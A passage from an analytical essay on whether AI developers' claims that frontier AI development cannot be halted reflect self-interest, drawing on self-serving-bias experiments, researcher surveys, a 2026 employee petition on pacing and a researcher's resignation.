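Critics also see self-interest in calls to slow down, which weakens their charge that developers act out of self-interest when they say development cannot be halted. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out smaller competitors. When Amodei called for a slower pace in 2026, Reed Albergotti of Semafor described slowing down as good business for Anthropic.

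Each accusation could be correct, since a company might gain most from a mild slowdown that preserved its lead and lose a great deal from a halt. But a reader who expects Amodei to say the same things whether he is sincere or driven by profit should not change their estimate of his motives after reading his essays.

Some versions of the charge can be tested. If Sacks is right, Anthropic should favour rules that burden small companies more than large ones. Anthropic supported SB 53, which does roughly the reverse, since its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. In 2026 Anthropic also refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. Refusing a powerful customer may help with recruitment and reputation, but a company interested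 only in money would probably have agreed.

The profit explanation better predicts the kind of restraint that companies propose, since pacing benefits a leader while a pause benefits the companies behind it. Musk signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause the same month he incorporated xAI, which had no model yet. Amodei proposed pacing when Anthropic was ahead. These are only two cases, and both men had warned about AI's dangers for years, but critics could have predicted both positions beforehand.

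Conduct that goes against a company's interests would better distinguish between the explanations. If Anthropic fell a year behind OpenAI, a slower pace would no longer protect its lead. A company that wanted pacing for commercial reasons would then have reason to drop the idea or ask for a fixed ceiling instead, but one that feared the technology would still want OpenAI to slow down, even if that meant staying second.

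## Experiments and surveys on whether belief follows interest

Anthropic's accounts show how much money depends on continuing development, but not whether that money changes what anyone believes. Testing this directly would mean giving shares to a random half of the world's AI executives and then asking all of them about China, which nobody can do. Economists have run roughly similar experiments, mostly with students and a few with professionals.

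### Two sides of a lawsuit

The classic experiments, reviewed in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein 1997), use a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist demanded $100,000 from a driver. Pairs of students read the same 27 pages of evidence, one as plaintiff and the other as defendant. Each privately guessed what a judge had awarded and earned a bonus for a close guess. They then had half an hour to settle. If they failed, the judge's figure applied and both paid court costs.

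In an experiment with about 90 pairs of students, half the students learned which side they were on before they read the evidence and half learned afterwards. In a later experiment with 49 pairs, some students had to list the weaknesses of their own case before bargaining.

| Condition | Gap between the two sides' guesses | Pairs that failed to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Learned their side before reading | $18,555 | 28% |
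| Learned their side after reading | $6,936 | 6% |
| Later experiment, no extra task | $21,783 | 35% |
| Later experiment, listed own weaknesses | $4,674 | 4% |

The students guessed in private and earned more for accuracy, so they had no reason to exaggerate, and most of them probably believed what they wrote. The samples were small, and economists in the 1990s didn't register their analyses in advance. But Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a study of people with real money at stake. Union and school board presidents in Pennsylvania named the districts they considered comparable to their own for setting teachers' pay. Teachers in the districts the unions listed earned on average $711 a year more than those in the districts the boards listed, and strikes were more common where the two lists differed more.

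AI developers are like the students who knew their side before reading the evidence. Evidence about whether Beijing would accept a halt is at least as ambiguous as the evidence about a traffic accident, and someone at Anthropic or OpenAI reads it already knowing which answer would let the company continue. Listing the weaknesses of their own case would take developers very little effort, but Amodei's January essay contains no such list for the claim that nobody can stop.

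### Thinking worse of others when it helps

The claim that rivals would carry on is a belief about other people's conduct, so *Conveniently Upset*, an experiment by Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2015), is closer to the AI case. The researchers let some players take up to eight of a partner's tokens and others only two. The partner separately chose whether to accept a kickback that would make everyone's tokens worth less. The limit on taking was unrelated to the partner's honesty, but players who could take more did so, and they also thought that more partners would accept the kickback.

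If that result is sound, a developer who wants to race will tend to think worse of its rivals. But the sample was small, and a later experiment casts doubt on it. Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber (2020), in *On self-serving strategic beliefs*, had players decide whether to take money from an opponent to prevent the opponent from harming them. A player who wanted the money therefore had a motive to believe the opponent would do harm. The researchers paid for accurate beliefs and found no difference between the players' beliefs and those of observers who had nothing to gain.

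This second game resembles the reasoning "we must act before they do" fairly closely, and self-interest had no visible effect on beliefs in it. So the evidence that people misjudge their own case is stronger than the evidence that they malign their rivals when it suits them. Critics who say that developers exaggerate the Chinese threat to excuse themselves are relying on the weaker evidence.

### Mice, markets and replacements

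Other experiments measure how people act when someone else might do the same thing anyway. In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) offered German students a choice between taking €10 and saving a healthy laboratory mouse that would otherwise die. When students decided alone, 46% took the money. When a seller who could save the mouse bargained with a buyer over how to split €20, 72% of sellers were willing to let the mouse die for €10 or less. With several buyers and sellers, 76% of sellers were.

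Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. But their traders had several rounds in which to give way, while the students who decided alone chose only once. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2023) tested this in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* and attributed the decline to repetition rather than trading. *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber and colleagues, 2023) pooled 45 experiments by different research teams, with more than 18,000 participants in total. On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.085 standard deviations, which is about enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of moral behaviour to the 47th.

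Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) tested something closer to the replacement argument in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*. They put students in groups of eight and told them that all eight mice would die if even one member took the money. The share who took it rose from about 46% to nearly 60%.

Those students could reasonably conclude that refusing would almost certainly save nothing, though two in five refused the money anyway. If each of the other seven had a 54% chance of refusing, the rate among students who decided alone, the chance that all seven would refuse was 0.54⁷, or a little over 1%. The experiment therefore shows that the replacement argument changes what people do when it is nearly true, but it doesn't show that people believe the argument because it is convenient.

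*The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) found that people were more likely to commit a selfish act when someone else would otherwise do it, but only where no social norm already classed the act as immoral. Frontier development seems to lack such a norm for now, since most people don't regard a job at OpenAI as they would a job making nerve gas. If so, a change in what engineers and their friends consider acceptable could weaken the excuse that someone else would do it anyway, even without new evidence about China.

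### From €10 to $20 billion

An Anthropic founder's stake is about two billion times larger than the sum Falk and Szech offered. Larger stakes increase the temptation to believe whatever protects them, but they also make mistakes more harmful, and an executive who is wrong about AI could die as a result. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger when the stakes are that large.

A study of competitive debaters suggests that the bias also occurs outside the laboratory. Debating tournaments assign speakers to a side at random. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) asked experienced debaters for their own factual beliefs and found that these had shifted towards the side they had to defend. The shift was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it remained after an hour of hearing both sides, and a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy did not remove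 it.

An executive who has spent years telling journalists that frontier development cannot be halted is more like those debaters than like a student with a mouse. Unlike the debaters, though, executives choose their side, perhaps because they already believed it. They are also corrected less than the students in the lawsuit, who eventually learned the judge's decision. No government has made Beijing an offer that would show whether the executives are right.

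Developers' judgement of whether a halt is possible is therefore probably at least somewhat biased. But we can't infer the size of that bias from the experiments, because a gap of $18,555 in a mock lawsuit can't be converted into percentage points of confidence about a treaty.

### What AI researchers want

If interest shapes beliefs about AI, researchers whose pay depends on frontier development should give different answers from those whose pay doesn't. Few surveys allow the comparison. AI Impacts has run the largest series, and Grace and colleagues (2025) published the results of its October 2023 round. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) splits a much smaller sample by occupation. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a third survey, by the news site Cybernews.

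| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,778 published AI researchers | Which pace of AI progress over five years would make them most optimistic for humanity | Slower 35%, current pace 27%, faster 38% |
| Field | 111 AI experts | When we should build AGI: never; eventually but not soon; soon but not as fast as possible; as fast as possible | Safety researchers mostly "eventually, but not soon"; industry divided, with about a third preferring rapid development |
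| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 authors of AI papers | Whether to slow the most advanced systems | Nearly 40% would slow them |

Opinion may have moved since 2023. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This may be the Cybernews survey, with the respondents who would stop development added to those who would slow it. In any case, a hundred volunteers are a poor basis for measuring a trend, particularly when the question has changed.

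Only Field's survey compares the groups, and it is too small to be much use. He writes that 36 industry professionals preferred rapid development, but his percentages imply that only 14 of the 86 people who gave an occupation worked in industry, so he presumably meant 36%, which is five people. Industry respondents agreed more than academics that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI (an average of 3.57 against 3.27, on a scale from 1 for strongly disagree to 5), but disagreed more that safety work wastes time (1.86 against 2.29). Chance could easily produce either difference, and "industry" here means any company, not only the few at the frontier.

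AI Impacts sent out its most recent survey in December 2024, and researchers analysed 1,580 replies. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers think people at frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power at 10%, and the mean was about 18%. So people can give a high estimate of the danger without working at a company that advertises its own power. But this sample is the wrong one for finding out whether people at OpenAI give a higher or lower figure.

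Small changes in wording can also affect answers more than the respondent's employer does. In the same round, researchers expected machines to have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They said 2098 when asked instead when machines could take over every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with samples that may favour people optimistic about the field. It also describes the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which forecasts AI's progress and its effects on society, but not whether anyone should or could stop development.

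Interviews better show what people inside the companies think. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at frontier companies, four who had left one and nine academics. The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to AI that automates AI research, while the academics saw more obstacles. Twenty of the 25 named such automation as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

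These employees took the most alarming scenario more seriously than outsiders did, contrary to the simple prediction that self-interest leads employees to play down dangers their employers create. Self-interest could still explain the result, because the belief that superintelligence is close makes a company's shares valuable and its work seem urgent. Academics have incentives too. One told Field and colleagues that raising such scenarios risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another said that academic culture rewards criticism.

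The 25 participants also discussed "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers, and disagreed about whether they were a good idea. Both supporters and opponents raised the problem of enforcement, and a researcher at a frontier company called verification "a nightmare". Nearly all participants favoured more transparency. But only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and some were invited through personal contacts, so the proportions aren't reliable.

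### Wanting a halt and thinking it possible

All three questions in the table are about what respondents would like. Someone who thinks slower progress would be best for humanity may also think no treaty could achieve it. Amodei and Hassabis took roughly that position together at Davos in January 2026. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), both favoured a slower pace but doubted whether an international agreement was feasible. The paper suggests surveying American and Chinese experts on the risks and the best ways to address them, and predicts that their answers would conflict at first. Asking each group which forms of verification it would trust would bear directly on feasibility.

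Public polls have the same limit. In September 2026 Public First polled more than 2,000 people for Politico in each of six countries (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain). Between 45% and 51% agreed that AI was already advanced enough and that further development should pause, while between 31% and 40% wanted to continue with more powerful models. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarises an American poll from the same month as showing that people wanted to slow development but not stop it. Roussel and colleagues cite earlier polling by the Future of Life Institute, in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. That is more a condition than a halt, and many executives would say they accept it.

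Most of these respondents have no shares in a frontier developer, and more of them want a pause than want to press on. They have no special knowledge of chip registries or the Politburo. Their opinion matters to feasibility only because it affects whether an American government could impose a halt and survive the next election. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 44% supported a pause and 40% opposed it, so his voters aren't clearly asking him to keep his promise not to let anyone "stifle" AI. But nearly half of them also said that the United States must not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Some voters presumably hold both views, and a politician could act on either.

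### What the employees signed

The employees' petition of July 2026 looks like the best evidence against the idea that belief follows interest, because the signers work for the companies that a slowdown would restrain. On the petition's website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they ask the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and say that society "may need the option to buy time". They do not ask anyone to slow down now. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quotes the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying that "they don't want a pause".

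The signers also accept part of the developers' claim. Their statement says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. They disagree with "untenable" only because they think governments could build those tools.

*Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the open letter's signatory list, shows 1,134 signatures by the evening of 28 July, including 533 from staff at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total later reached 1,386. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* uses staff numbers from LinkedIn to estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's workforce signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Most employees didn't sign, which could mean they were opposed, busy, indifferent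 or cautious.

The petition is good evidence that many insiders are worried, but weak evidence that they would give up money to act on that worry. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios. Employees don't take much of a risk by signing something their boss supports, although 267 people on the July list withheld their names, so some of them must have seen a risk. An international effort to develop tools also wouldn't reduce the value of anyone's shares this year.

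Seventy signers on the July list added comments, some of which are more revealing than the statement. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Alex Zhao, also at OpenAI, thought that American companies could feasibly coordinate and that a race with China was the much bigger problem. Danny Sawyer of Google thought any attempt at pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because he would rather governments planned it than improvised it. Jeff Klingner, also of Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in both countries and all the companies can see that the others want to slow down too. He was describing what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which each player is willing to cooperate if assured that the others will.

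People with similar employers and incentives disagree about whether a halt could work, so their incentives can't fully explain their views. Those incentives might still push everyone's estimate in the same direction.

### A researcher who left before his shares vested

Jacob Coxon, whose name is on the July list, later gave up much more than he had by signing. Khaleej Times' *'Risks are serious': Anthropic CEO calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that he had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. He resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, after four months there, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he told Axios he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which a halt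 would probably make less valuable.

Coxon's account of his colleagues, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* (2026) translates at length, is useful because it doesn't accuse them of lying. He wrote that many people at OpenAI haven't deeply absorbed the danger, while those at Anthropic understand it but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. He told Axios there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. Di Tella and colleagues claimed to find the same pattern in their experiment with tokens. Coxon is only one witness, and he had just quit and had reason to describe the place he left as mistaken. But Mills also reports him saying he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast competitors, which a man trying only to damage the company would have left out.

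He was optimistic about coordination and thought that the Hugging Face attack had made agreements among American companies more practical. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he did not think the world was on course to avoid a global race, and that he said avoiding one might take costly steps such as "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". So someone who had worked on frontier pretraining at both companies considered a coordinated halt at least worth attempting.

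Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger kept his job. Two people can evidently share a view of the danger and disagree about whether to stay, so a resignation is weaker evidence of someone's beliefs than it appears.

### Critics of a halt who own no part of it

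People without a developer's stake have also argued that a halt would be unworkable or harmful. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor did so in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which opposes policies that try to keep powerful AI in few hands. They argue that such policies would be hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, and that trying would concentrate power and make society less resilient. Kapoor once worked at Facebook, but both have built their reputations on criticising the AI industry's exaggerations.

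Their argument is strong against attempts to stop a given capability from ever spreading, because falling costs will defeat such attempts. It is weaker against a limit on the next frontier training run, which still takes tens of thousands of chips. They also doubt that superintelligence of the kind Amodei describes is coming soon, or that it would escape human control. They therefore see little danger for a halt to avert, and would not think one worthwhile even if inspectors could enforce it perfectly.

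Nora Belrose made a different case in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), written when she led interpretability research at the nonprofit EleutherAI. She argued that safety researchers learn by working with capable models, that a realistic pause would not cover every country, and that capabilities would jump suddenly when it ended. EleutherAI wasn't competing at the frontier, but it published open models and took donations from AI companies including Stability AI and Hugging Face, so strict controls could have hurt its own work. She was also more optimistic than most safety researchers that alignment would prove tractable.

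These three show that a person can reach the developers' conclusion without sharing their financial interest, which weakens the case of critics who treat the conclusion itself as a sign of bias. But this gives the developers only limited support, because all three reached it partly by judging the danger to be smaller. Amodei thinks AI could be catastrophic and still calls a halt undesirable, so he can't use Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons unless he also accepts their view of the risk.

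People who own no shares in AI companies aren't necessarily neutral either. A role and a few dollars were enough to make the students in the lawsuit experiment interpret evidence in their own favor. Researchers at MIRI, who drafted the treaty for a halt, have argued for years that superintelligence would kill everyone, and it would be embarrassing for them to conclude that it won't. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued the opposite in a book and a newsletter.

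### Who takes the job in the first place

Even if a large, well-designed survey found that employees of frontier companies are more likely than outsiders to call a halt impossible, their pay need not have changed anyone's mind. Suppose 1,000 researchers are evenly divided on the question. Those who think a halt possible are reluctant to work on something they believe the world could stop, so only 10% of them join a frontier company, compared with 20% of the others. The companies then employ 50 people who think a halt possible and 100 who don't, so two thirds of their staff call it impossible, compared with 47% of the researchers outside.

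Departures like Coxon's would widen the gap. If ten of the 50 resigned in protest, the share of remaining staff who call a halt impossible would rise from 67% to 71%. People inside the companies described a related kind of selection to Field and colleagues, saying that "deep believers" often leave academia to join the companies. They are convinced that AI will soon be enormously powerful, which could make them keener on a halt or more certain that nobody would agree to one.

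Selection also makes it easier to believe that the developers are sincere. A company that attracts people who already think AI is unstoppable will be full of employees who say so honestly, and its leaders will seldom hear a colleague disagree. To separate the effect of selection from that of money, a researcher would have to ask the same people whether a halt could work before they joined, when their shares vested, and after they sold them.
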